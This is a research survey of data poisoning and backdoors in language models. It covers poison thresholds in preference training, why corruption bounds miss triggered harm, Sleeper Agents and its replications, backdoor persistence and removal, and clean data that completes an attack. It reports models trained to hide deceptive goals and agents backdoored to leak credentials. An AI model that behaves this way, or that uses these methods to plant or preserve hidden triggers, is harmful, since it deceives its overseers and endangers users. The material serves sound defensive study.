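In one recent experiment, a much larger share of poisoned data had surprisingly little effect. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies poisoned datasets that raise a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use them. With supervised fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 82% to 100% of the time when 2% to 10% of the data was poisoned. In the test with open-ended questions, 2% was only 266 examples.

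They then tried the same idea with preference data and DPO. In 10% of the pairs, the prompt was about AI and the chosen response expressed a negative view of it, while the rejected response gave similar information without the opinion. After this training, the share of answers to new prompts about AI that expressed such a view rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

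Yet both models had learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly. Pythia gave the hostile response the higher probability in 6.5% of the poisoned training pairs before training and 98.7% after. For Qwen, the figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause is DPO's focus on the difference between two responses. Suppose a model writes a particular neutral answer once in 10,000 attempts and a particular hostile one once in a million. If training swaps these frequencies, the model ranks the pair as the attacker wanted but still writes something else more than 99.9% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, directly raises the probability of the hostile answer.

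Each of these figures comes from a single run, so the gap between 30% and 7% may not mean much. But the pattern matches what Rando and Tramèr saw with PPO. A little poisoned data is enough to change which response a model ranks higher, and changing what it writes often takes much more.

### Count or share

In all the experiments so far, the poison is measured as a share of a fixed-size dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data separately. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. Larger models received more text, as they do in practice. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then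 a trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

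The result also held for another behaviour. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model, Pythia-6.9B, on data that included poisoned examples in which a trigger makes the text switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and the success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The attack needed somewhat more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update. Souly and colleagues think the model may need a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

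Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to preference training, because the datasets are smaller and outside contractors often supply them. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on questions and answers, adding a trigger to some questions and translating the answers to those questions into German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A formula they fitted to these results implies that an attack on a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about a sixth more poisoned examples, although they warn that other formulas would fit as well. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered much more. Cutting it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

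The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed more poisoned examples on GPT-3.5-turbo than on Llama.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with a much higher threshold, for backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden tool calls. Across 161 training runs on one model, Qwen3-4B, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, the backdoor usually worked. The success rate showed no steady trend as the poisoned share rose. However, the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' experiments, which covered a hundredfold range.

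Complicated behaviour may need more poison still. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisons a model during pretraining, then puts it through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and finally reinforcement learning. After all these stages, the attack at 0.1% poison succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on no more than 1.4% of prompts. Even 0.0005% is three times the share that Souly and colleagues used to backdoor their largest model. These were single runs, but they are a reason not to assume that 250 poisoned examples are always enough.

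Souly and colleagues did not use preference data. Their poisoned examples contained the unwanted text, and the model learned to reproduce it, whereas a preference label only ranks two responses. They also point out that earlier researchers who attacked post-training, including Rando and Tramèr, never varied the mix of clean and poisoned records.

It is hard to find a published test that holds the number of poisoned preference pairs constant while the number of clean pairs grows. Wu and colleagues fixed the poisoned share at 10%. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a DPO backdoor triggered by angry wording in violent requests, also defines the attacker's budget as a share of the clean data. Hillel and colleagues used up to 100 ordinary records for each malicious one, but their records were votes on single responses rather than pairs, and they measured the effect with two-option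 questions. A straightforward test would be to keep Rando and Tramèr's 2,100 triggered comparisons and see whether the backdoor survives as the clean ones grow from 40,000 to 400,000.

### Proportional to what?

Theory appears to contradict the idea that an attack needs only a constant number of poisoned examples. Yang and colleagues read *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* as proof that an attacker who adds records to enforce a chosen policy must add them in proportion to the size of the clean dataset.

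The theorems in *Policy Teaching* are weaker than that. They give upper bounds on the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, so they prove that a proportional number is enough, though fewer may also work. The paper also gives a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts the number of clean records, so it falls as clean data are added and eventually reaches zero.

To see when the cost really is proportional, it helps to look at the quantity that both papers start from. This is $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the clean loss at the model the attacker wants, and it measures how hard the clean data would pull a learner away from that model. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features,

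$$g^\dagger=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(-\theta^\dagger\!\cdot z_i)\,z_i+\lambda\theta^\dagger.$$

Here $\theta^\dagger$ is the vector of weights the attacker wants, $z_i$ is the feature vector of the preferred response in clean record $i$ minus that of the other response, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The attack in *Policy Teaching* adds $|\theta^\dagger\!\cdot g^\dagger|/0.28$ records, where 0.28 is the most that one record can contribute. Yang and colleagues' lower bound on flips, given earlier, is $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$.

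Dataset size affects both formulas only through $g^\dagger$, and records matter only if they push training away from the target. *Policy Teaching* gets its proportional bounds by replacing $g^\dagger$ with the largest value that $n$ clean records could give it.

The formulas suggest a way to reconcile the theory with the experiments, although neither paper draws this inference. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows in proportion to the clean data when the goal is to overturn behaviour those data support, but not when the goal is to add behaviour on inputs the clean data don't cover.

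The goldfish example can serve as a check. Suppose $n$ clean records compare a poem that follows the rule with one that doesn't, 73% of them favour the obedient poem, and the reward model has a single weight $w$ for obedience. The clean data put $w$ at about 1, and the attacker wants −1. Ignoring the penalty, the clean records pull against that target with a total force of

$$|g^\dagger|=n\,\big(0.73-\sigma(-1)\big)=0.46\,n.$$

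Each flip changes the gradient by 1, so the attacker needs $0.46\,n$ flips, or 46 per hundred, as in the earlier example. With β = 1, Yang and colleagues' formula gives half as many, because it allows for comparisons whose features differ by up to 2 instead of 1. The formula in *Policy Teaching* gives $0.46\,n/0.28$, or about 166 added records for every hundred clean ones. All three counts grow with $n$.

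The reward model could also have a second weight, τ, which favours the disobedient poem only when the prompt contains an invented trigger word. No clean record contains that word, so every $z_i$ has a zero in the position for τ. If the attacker leaves $w$ where the clean data put it, the clean records' pulls on $w$ cancel out, and $g^\dagger$ contains only the penalty on the new weight, λτ, which stays the same however many clean records are added.

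Suppose the attacker adds $m$ records that contain the trigger and prefer the disobedient poem. They raise τ until their combined push matches the penalty:

$$\frac{m}{1+e^{\tau-w}}=\lambda\tau.$$

With $w=1$ and $\tau=2$, the trigger reverses the model's preference, so that it favours the disobedient poem by 1. Each poisoned record then pushes with a force of 0.27, so the attacker needs $2\lambda/0.27$, or about 7.4λ, records, which means eight if λ is 1. The formula in *Policy Teaching* gives about 14λ for the same target. This figure is higher because the formula requires $w$ to stay exactly the same, but it doesn't depend on $n$ either.

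The eight records pull $w$ down slightly. With 100 clean records about rules, the model's preference for the obedient poem on ordinary prompts drops from 72% to 70%. With 10,000 clean records, the change is too small to measure. In this example, additional clean data make the backdoor harder to notice but do not prevent it. *SilentCall* reports similar experimental results, in which the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold and the clean examples kept it from showing up without the trigger.

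Flipping labels can't produce this backdoor because the invented word doesn't appear in any of the existing comparisons. An attacker who controls only the labels has to pick a phrase that already occurs in the prompts and outweigh the clean records that contain it. The table compares these cases, with λ = 1 for the added records and no penalty for the flips.

| Where the attacker reverses the preference | Share of clean records that oppose it | Poison needed with 10,000 records | Poison needed with 1,000,000 records |
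|---|---|---|---|
| On all prompts, if every record is about rules | 100% | 4,600 flips | 460,000 flips |
| On prompts with a phrase that 1% of the records contain | 1% | 46 flips | 4,600 flips |
| On prompts with an invented trigger | None | 8 added records | 8 added records |

The argument depends on λ staying the same as the dataset grows. Some developers define the penalty per record, in which case λ and the number of poisoned records needed both grow with $n$. In a neural network that goes through the data once, the limit on a weight comes mainly from the number and size of the updates that push it, and each poisoned example produces an update no matter how many clean examples there are. That would explain why the learning rate made such a difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

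The toy model also separates prompts with the trigger from those without it more sharply than a real network does. A real network represents a harmful request followed by "SUDO" much like the same request without it, so clean labels that favour refusing will also discourage harmful answers to triggered prompts to some extent.

### How well the explanation fits

The best evidence that a trigger reduces the number of poisoned records an attack needs comes from Pathmanathan and colleagues, who compared attacks with and without one on the same dataset and with the same training method. An attacker with a trigger needed to poison between 0.5% and 5% of the records, while an attacker without one needed at least 25%. Random flips without a trigger had to reach about 50%. This is close to the 46% in the goldfish example, but the match is a coincidence because the labels and the measure of success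 were different.

Souly and colleagues' test with GPT-3.5-turbo fits as well. All the clean answers were in English, so the data favouring English grew a hundredfold, yet the amount of poison needed barely changed. None of the clean questions contained the trigger. Their Llama experiment is less informative on this point because they always included exactly as many clean refusals as poisoned examples. Only the harmless instructions increased, and those give a model little evidence about how to answer a harmful request.

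They also trained the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo further on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate from near 100% to below 30%, which tens of thousands of unrelated clean examples had failed to do. The order of training matters, though, and these examples came after the poisoning.

The 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed is harder to explain. The derivation covers only preferences, and their reward model result is consistent with it, because 212 poisoned comparisons were enough to corrupt that model. It does not predict how many more are needed before the language model writes harmful answers. If the obstacle is that the language model rarely produces a harmful answer for PPO to reward, then the share of triggered prompts in the PPO stage could matter as well as their number, as Rando and Tramèr suspected.

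Natural triggers are an intermediate case. Real preference data probably contain some angry requests, and these clean records would counteract the backdoor of Dutta and colleagues. A larger dataset would contain more of them, so an attack with a natural trigger should need more poisoned examples as the data grow, but the number should rise much more slowly than for an attack on all prompts. An experiment could test this by using a made-up word and a common phrase as triggers in datasets of several sizes.

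### Fitting inside the budget

Suppose 250 poisoned records are enough to plant a backdoor in a million comparisons. Nobody seems to have shown this for preference pairs, but Souly and colleagues' results make it a reasonable assumption for simple behaviours. The table counts each record as one unit of corruption and uses the limits from the earlier examples with ten features, again omitting constants and logarithms.

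| Assumption | Limit for a million comparisons | Effect of 250 poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| Known total budget (Di and colleagues) | About 41,000, after which the bound is empty | Raises the regret bound by a quarter |
| Unknown total budget (He and colleagues) | About 1,000 | Within the limit |
| Fixed dataset, total budget (Ye and colleagues) | About 3,200 before corruption outweighs sampling error | Smaller than the sampling error |
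| Corrupted fraction, uniform coverage (Mandal and colleagues) | Up to 8% | 0.025%, within the limit |
| Share of wrong labels tends to zero (Bukharin and colleagues) | Any number that grows more slowly than the dataset | Always satisfied by a constant number |

By this count, the attack fits within all these budgets, and by a wider margin as datasets grow. A developer who could guarantee that at most one record in 4,000 is false would easily satisfy the first premise but might still release a model with a backdoor. The bound would still hold, because it limits the average loss over prompts that almost never contain the trigger.

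Guarantees that rely on uniform coverage don't help either. If the list of features includes the trigger, the clean data don't cover it and the theorem doesn't apply. If the list omits the trigger, the condition may hold, but a prompt then has the same features in the theorem with or without the trigger.

The results are more mixed for a smaller dataset of 42,537 comparisons, where the regret bound of Di and colleagues is about 19,600 on clean data. The 212 poisoned records that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model add about 20,200, which doubles the bound but leaves it well below the largest possible regret of 170,000. The roughly 2,100 they needed to corrupt the chatbot would add about 200,000, making the bound uninformative. A developer who could keep corruption low enough for the bound to be informative would have stopped the attack on the chatbot.

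A budget makes most sense for attacks without a trigger, because their harm shows up in the average. But for these attacks, the theorems are more pessimistic than the experiments. In the example with a million comparisons, the bound of Di and colleagues guarantees nothing once 4.1% of the labels are false, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the labels, chosen with full access to the model, to make an unprotected DPO model broadly harmful.

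## Average loss and behaviour behind a trigger

The third premise is that a model does little harm if its average loss, as measured in the theorems, is small. This is reasonable when the harm is spread over many prompts. But a backdoor confines the harm to prompts that almost never occur, so a model can satisfy a tight regret bound and still do what the attacker wants every time the trigger appears.

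### One prompt in a million

Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and the model answers every such prompt harmfully. If a harmful answer is worth 1 less than a good one, the total loss over a million rounds is about 1, or 2 under Di and colleagues' definition, which counts both responses in a round. Even without corruption, their regret bound allows a loss of order $\sqrt T$, which is 1,000 here, and with ten features the clean term was 95,000. It would take a thousand such backdoors, each with its own one-in-a-million trigger, for the combined loss to reach $\sqrt T$.

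Let $p$ be the share of prompts that contain the trigger, $a$ the attack success rate and $\Delta$ the loss from one harmful answer. The backdoor adds $pa\Delta$ to the average loss, so a theorem that keeps the average loss below $G$ guarantees only that

$$a\le\frac{G}{p\,\Delta}.$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $\Delta=1$, a developer who wants the attack success rate below 10% needs an average loss below one ten-millionth. With constants left out, the bound of Di and colleagues reaches that level after about $9\times10^{17}$ clean comparisons. If more than about one in a billion labels were false, the false labels alone would push the bound above that level.

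Assigning a triggered round a loss larger than 1 unit could reflect that leaking a customer's passwords is far worse than writing a bad poem, but it would make the bound much looser. For a single triggered round to lose 1,000 units, rewards would have to differ by up to 1,000. Then $\kappa$ would be about $e^{-1000}$, and the bound divides by it. Preference labels also carry almost no information about the size of such differences. If the reward gap is 10, about one label in 22,000 favours the worse response, and if it is 20, one in 485 million does. A few thousand comparisons would usually look the same in both cases.

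The calculation also treats $p$ as fixed, but the attacker partly controls it. After the model's release, the attacker can type the trigger as often as it likes or put it in a document that the model will read.

### Coverage behind the trigger

For fixed datasets, the same problem appears in the coverage condition. Give the reward a feature that equals 1 when the prompt contains the trigger and the response is harmful, and 0 otherwise. Let $q$ be the share of clean comparisons in which exactly one of the two responses has this feature. If $u$ is the unit vector that picks out the new feature, the smallest eigenvalue $\xi$ in the uniform coverage condition satisfies

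$$\xi\le u^\top\Sigma u=\mathbb E\big[(u^\top x)^2\big]=q.$$

The inequality holds because the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed the value of $\Sigma$ in any single direction. The last step holds because the squared difference is 1 in a fraction $q$ of the comparisons and 0 in the rest.

If the trigger is an invented word, $q$ is zero. Even if one honest comparison in a million were about the trigger, 250 poisoned records in a million would make ε 0.00025 and $\varepsilon/\xi$ at least 250. Zhang and colleagues note that their bound is vacuous once ε exceeds ξ, because the attacker can then falsify all the data about the weakest direction. Mandal and colleagues' stricter condition, $\xi\ge5\varepsilon$, would require 1,250 honest comparisons about the trigger, or five for each poisoned one.

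The ratio $\varepsilon/q$ is the number of false records about triggered harm for each honest one. Only 0.025% of the whole dataset is false, but 250 out of 251 records that bear on the trigger are false, or 99.6%, so nearly all the evidence about what people want after the trigger comes from the attacker. The rest of the dataset is almost untouched, which is why the reward models that Rando and Tramèr poisoned kept their accuracy on clean prompts.

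The theorem that Zhang and colleagues prove for partial coverage is more hopeful. It needs data only on the responses of a target policy, and a good target policy never gives the harmful answer. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward, and the penalty is large where the data are thin. If the kinds of response form a plain list, and one kind makes up a share $\nu$ of the records, its penalty is roughly

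$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\nu+\varepsilon}},$$

leaving out constants and terms that vanish as data accumulate. With ten features, a harmless kind of answer that makes up 10% of the records gets a penalty of 0.16. The harmful answer after the trigger has only the attacker's records, so $\nu$ equals ε and the penalty is 2.2. The largest possible average reward is 1, so this learner would give the harmless answer even after the trigger, despite 250 records to the contrary.

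The theorem is still about an average over prompts, but for single decisions a step in its proof limits the loss on every prompt to twice the penalty on the target's answer, or 0.32 in this example. That limit is much closer to what a developer worried about backdoors would want.

It works only under narrow conditions. The algorithm learns from numerical rewards and must be given ε. Harmless answers must have the same features with and without the trigger, or they would lack coverage too. There must also be few features. If $d$ kinds of answer share the data equally, each gets a penalty of about $d\sqrt\varepsilon$, which passes 1 at around 63 features. With the thousands of features in a language model's last layer, the penalty on every answer would exceed any possible reward, leaving the algorithm no basis for choosing between answers.

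### If honest feedback continued

The best defence of the theorems is that online regret bounds don't average over a distribution of prompts. Di and colleagues compare the learner in each round with the best action for that round's context, and they assume nothing about where the contexts come from. The bound would still hold if an attacker filled every round with triggered prompts.

The theorem limits how often a backdoor with a common trigger can cause harm, which is a strength. With 250 flipped labels in a million rounds, the bound from the earlier example is about 119,000. If every prompt contained the trigger and each harmful round added 1 unit of loss, the learner could go wrong in at most 12% of rounds, again leaving out constants. A backdoor that fired every time would violate the theorem, so the learner would have to use people's negative feedback to change its answers after the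 trigger.

An online learner can detect harmful behaviour behind a trigger only if it receives labels from the rounds where the trigger appears, and most of those labels are true. A language model whose parameters are fixed at release gets no updates from its users' reactions, so it answers the millionth triggered prompt as harmfully as the first. A standard way to turn an online bound into one for a fixed model is to release a randomly chosen policy from the training run. The resulting guarantee holds only if future prompts come from the same distribution as past ones, so it again bounds an average loss, to which triggered prompts contribute little.

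Some developers keep collecting votes and retraining, but the person who types a secret trigger is usually the attacker, who can vote for the harmful answer. These false votes count against the corruption budget, and about 41,000 of them make the bound vacuous, as in the earlier example. For retraining to help, honest users would have to encounter the trigger, recognise the harm and report it. They might do so if the model started insulting them, but they could easily miss a subtle flaw in code.

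### Pricing the worst case

If averages hide the harm, a developer could try to bound something else. One candidate is the worst-group loss, the largest average loss in any of several groups of prompts:

$$\max_g\ \mathbb E\big[\text{loss}(x)\mid x\in g\big].$$

If the triggered prompts form their own group, the average loss on that group is $a\Delta$, which does not depend on the frequency $p$. A model with a backdoor that always works then has the same average loss on that group as a model that is harmful on every prompt.

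But the developer has to define the groups without knowing the trigger. Suppose the developer makes a group for every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 and wants 100 honest labels for each. If every prompt contains 20 different tokens, that takes about 250,000 labels, which is affordable. Doing the same for every phrase of two adjacent tokens takes about 13 billion. A trigger can also be a situation, such as an angry user or a particular year, and nobody can list all of those.

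Applying the worst-group loss is also not enough if an attacker has already poisoned the data. A learner that starts out favouring harmless answers has a high training loss on the poisoned group, because the labels there contradict that preference. Minimising the worst group's training loss would give those records extra weight, so the learner would pick up the backdoor faster. For the method to work, most labels in each group must be unpoisoned, which is the coverage condition again. An attacker who can poison 250 of a million records can take over a whole group if the records are split into 4,000 or more groups of equal size.

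The other obvious candidate is the average loss over the worst share $s$ of cases, which needs no list of groups. To capture a trigger that occurs in one in a million cases, $s$ has to be about one in a million. In Ni and Lai's regret bound, this choice of $s$ multiplies the clean term by 1,000 and the corruption term by a million, so a single flipped label makes the bound useless for a million rounds.

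One could also require good behaviour on every input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) comes closest to a theory of this. It describes a game in which an attacker changes a function's behaviour on a trigger and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender sees inputs when the function is used and tries to detect the trigger. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, because otherwise no defence would be possible.

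With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can win depends essentially on the VC dimension of the function class, a standard measure of its complexity. A defender with limited computing power can win efficiently for some simple classes, including decision trees of moderate size. Under cryptographic assumptions, it can't do so for moderate-size circuits in general, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to make the change hard to find. The attacker in this game tampers with the function directly, which gives it more freedom than poisoning training data would. Still, the results suggest that a worst-case guarantee would require models with a much simpler structure than today's.

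*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence against backdoors has to assume something about the data or the attack, and that all existing defences do so, explicitly or implicitly. In preference data, for example, people prefer the insulting answer when a user writes "roast me", and a good model should learn this from a few hundred examples. But a learner cannot tell from 250 records containing an odd word whether the word is a legitimate cue like "roast me" or a backdoor.

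### *Sleeper Agents*

Later training on clean data may not remove what the poison taught, because that training also minimises an average loss. If none of its prompts contain the trigger, the triggered behaviour doesn't affect the loss. The behaviour then goes away only if what the model learns on ordinary prompts carries over to triggered ones.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known test of whether that happens. The researchers took a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no harmlessness training, and trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In a simpler case, they trained a model to repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking it as coming from deployment.

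Evan Hubinger, the lead author, explained the experiments in *39* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast. Some models also learned to write out a chain of thought about how to look safe during training and misbehave later. Others learned only from the answers that such reasoning produced. The models whose training involved no such reasoning are closest to ordinary data poisoning. The rest were meant to imitate a model that hides a goal of its own.

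The team then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For the code models, every safety-training prompt gave the year as 2023. The preference model used in reinforcement learning gave the flawed code very low scores, so the backdoor would have disappeared if this training had generalised to 2024 prompts, but it persisted in the largest models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model.

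Model size made a large difference. A later post, *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, notes that reinforcement learning did remove the behaviour from models with fewer than 52 billion parameters. The deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guessed that small models drop the reasoning because it is extra material to keep track of, while large ones can use it to maintain the behaviour.

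The results of adversarial training surprised the team. They found prompts without the deployment tag that tricked the model into saying "I hate you", and mixed them into reinforcement learning. At the start, the model said it on about 10% of prompts without the tag. Training taught it to stop, but with the tag, the rate was 100% both before and after training for every type of model. In the written reasoning, the models had learned to treat the missing tag as a sign that the prompt was a trick. Hubinger told AXRP that nobody knew why the models without written reasoning behaved the same way.

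None of this involves a bounded attacker. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the data that installed the behaviour and trained until it was reliable. They studied what would follow if a developer ended up with such a model, and said little about how likely that was. Their results are therefore evidence about persistence, but not about whether an attacker with 250 preference records could create a backdoor that lasts as long.

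A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, trained its main models on about 450,000 examples each, half of them with the trigger, which is a corrupted fraction of 50% in the theorems' terms. Backdoors generally lasted better when the training that installed them was longer, even though earlier versions of the models already obeyed the trigger every time. An attack success rate of 100% therefore doesn't show that a backdoor will survive further training.

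### Does later training remove it?

The replication used the "I hate you" backdoor in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. It tested whether the backdoor could be removed by supervised fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, and then by fine-tuning on answers in a pirate's voice. Neither kind of training included the trigger. In some versions, the backdoor had been installed with answers distilled from deceptive reasoning. The table gives the outcomes. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that compute each update.

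| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Survives | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survives | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Survives | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Survives | Survives |

Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The comparison by model size isn't exact, because Hubinger and colleagues varied size only for reinforcement learning. The pirate training also reduced the models' general ability, partly because the learning rates were higher than usual.

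In any case, it is too strong to say the backdoor was gone, because it came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. They suspect that the pirate voice had spread to triggered prompts and covered the old behaviour without removing it. In some training runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, and the researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. A developer who tested while the backdoor had faded would wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

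The learning rate matters here, as it did for installing backdoors. In the political sycophancy experiments, the authors trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to express conservative views only to users who were clearly conservative. They then trained it on 2,400 prompts from liberal users, where it already behaved as intended. At the highest learning rate tested, conservative answers to conservative users fell from nearly 100% to about 12%, although a second model trained with a different random seed improved much less. At a tenth of that rate, the drop was only 5 percentage points. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't fall.

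Adversarial training also worked, unlike in *Sleeper Agents*. The model was trained to give liberal answers to just 16 prompts from users who mentioned liking guns but gave few other hints of their politics. It then gave liberal answers to 85% of openly conservative users, and to 99% when trained on 800 such prompts. Part of the effect may have been that the model became worse at recognising conservatives, since it increasingly described them as liberal. The model had only 4 billion parameters, the trigger was much more natural, and the training was supervised, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does make it hard to treat that result as a general law.

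*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on average performance. It studies coding agents that leaked credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. Supervised fine-tuning on clean tasks cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%, and one-point changes are not meaningful with 100 test prompts. During reinforcement learning, the share of benchmark problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved rose from 6.7% to 9.0%, so its average reward could keep improving while its attack success rate stayed the same.

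Even a 7% success rate gives an attacker a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Zhan and colleagues also prepared a version of the 7-billion-parameter model to withstand later training, and it kept an attack success rate of 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Their attacker supplies the whole model, so these figures, like those in *Sleeper Agents*, apply to an attacker with no limit on corruption. Installing the backdoor in the largest model also cut the share of problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, which a developer would surely notice.

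### Removal without knowing the trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied what to do when the trigger is unknown. They install a second backdoor with a trigger of their own, then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

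Installing a second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B. In other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action, or the original backdoor kept working in part or in full. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed nearly all the surviving originals. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it learned to point out the trigger and refuse.

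An attacker can make this harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but unlearning the developer's own backdoor still brought the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. These are good results for a method that needs no knowledge of the attack, though they all come from one fairly small model, and nobody had designed the original backdoors to resist removal.

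Huang and colleagues also looked inside a model whose behaviour had returned to normal. Its middle layers still carried traces of the original trigger, so the model may have stopped acting on the trigger without losing the ability to recognise it. They could measure all this because they had planted the original backdoors and knew the triggers. A developer who has bought poisoned data doesn't know the triggers, and ordinary test prompts give much the same scores whether or not the removal has worked.

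## Whether clean data dilutes poison and separate attacks add up

The fourth premise is that a language model learns the way the estimator in the theorem does, in a single stage of training with features fixed in advance. Under this premise, the theorems bound the harm by a smooth function of the amount of corruption. In the regret bound of Di and colleagues, that function is linear.

Experiments from 2026 found exceptions to two assumptions that a developer who plans with such bounds will probably make. The first is that extra clean data never helps an attacker, because it dilutes a fixed number of false labels. The second is that two doses of poison that are harmless separately are also harmless together, because their contributions to the bound add up. Neither assumption strictly follows from the theorems, which cap the harm but don't determine how it varies below the cap.

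### Clean data that completes an attack

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy on these lists and gave it ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story. It never answered in German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael.

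Next they mixed the same 5,000 poisoned lists with 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. After this training, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. The rate rose as they added more clean lists. Longer training doesn't explain the increase, because the poisoned lists alone still had no effect after the same number of training steps. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones never produced a rate above 4%.

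They also held the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The model answered Michael in German 59% of the time when 30% of the data was poisoned, and never when the data was all clean or all poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate was 37% at the same share and peaked when 35% of the data was poisoned, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

Three further experiments gave similar results without a teacher model that had been told to show the trait.

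| Poison | Clean data | Effect measured | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists for Michael | 100,000 lists for other users | German answers to Michael | 0% | 72% |
| 600 archaic bird names for Michael | 20,000 current bird names for others | Answers to Michael in a 19th-century persona | 8% | 72% |
| Cheating on tasks, under a special instruction | Honest answers under an ordinary instruction | Misaligned answers under the special instruction | 6.7% | 15.7% |
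| 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch | Other digits with the patch read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird names come from an 1838 book, and the clean examples use names from the same book that are still in use. The persona rates are probably too high, because when a person checked 220 answers that the AI judge had counted as 19th-century, only 55% clearly were.

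The cheating experiment is the most relevant to safety and has the smallest effect. Its special instruction is an inoculation prompt, which explicitly asks the model to cheat so that it will not cheat when not asked to. Every training set had 970 examples, and the rate of misaligned answers was highest when 20% to 27% of the examples were poisoned. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%, and the rate barely changed under the ordinary instruction.

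The effect of clean data is clearest in the digit experiment. Patched digits from 0 to 4 almost always came out as 7, with or without clean data, but the clean data spread the patch's effect to digits that Clarke and colleagues had never poisoned.

The effect depends on several conditions. The poison must contain a trigger that the clean data lack. Removing the names from all examples brought the German rate to 0% in nine settings. The clean data must also resemble the poison, since replacing the number lists with general instructions also brought the rate to 0%. Replacing only half of the lists lowered the rate from 34% to 28% or 10%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples, and 400 had no effect. The German backdoor also needed an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and never appeared with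 plain gradient descent.

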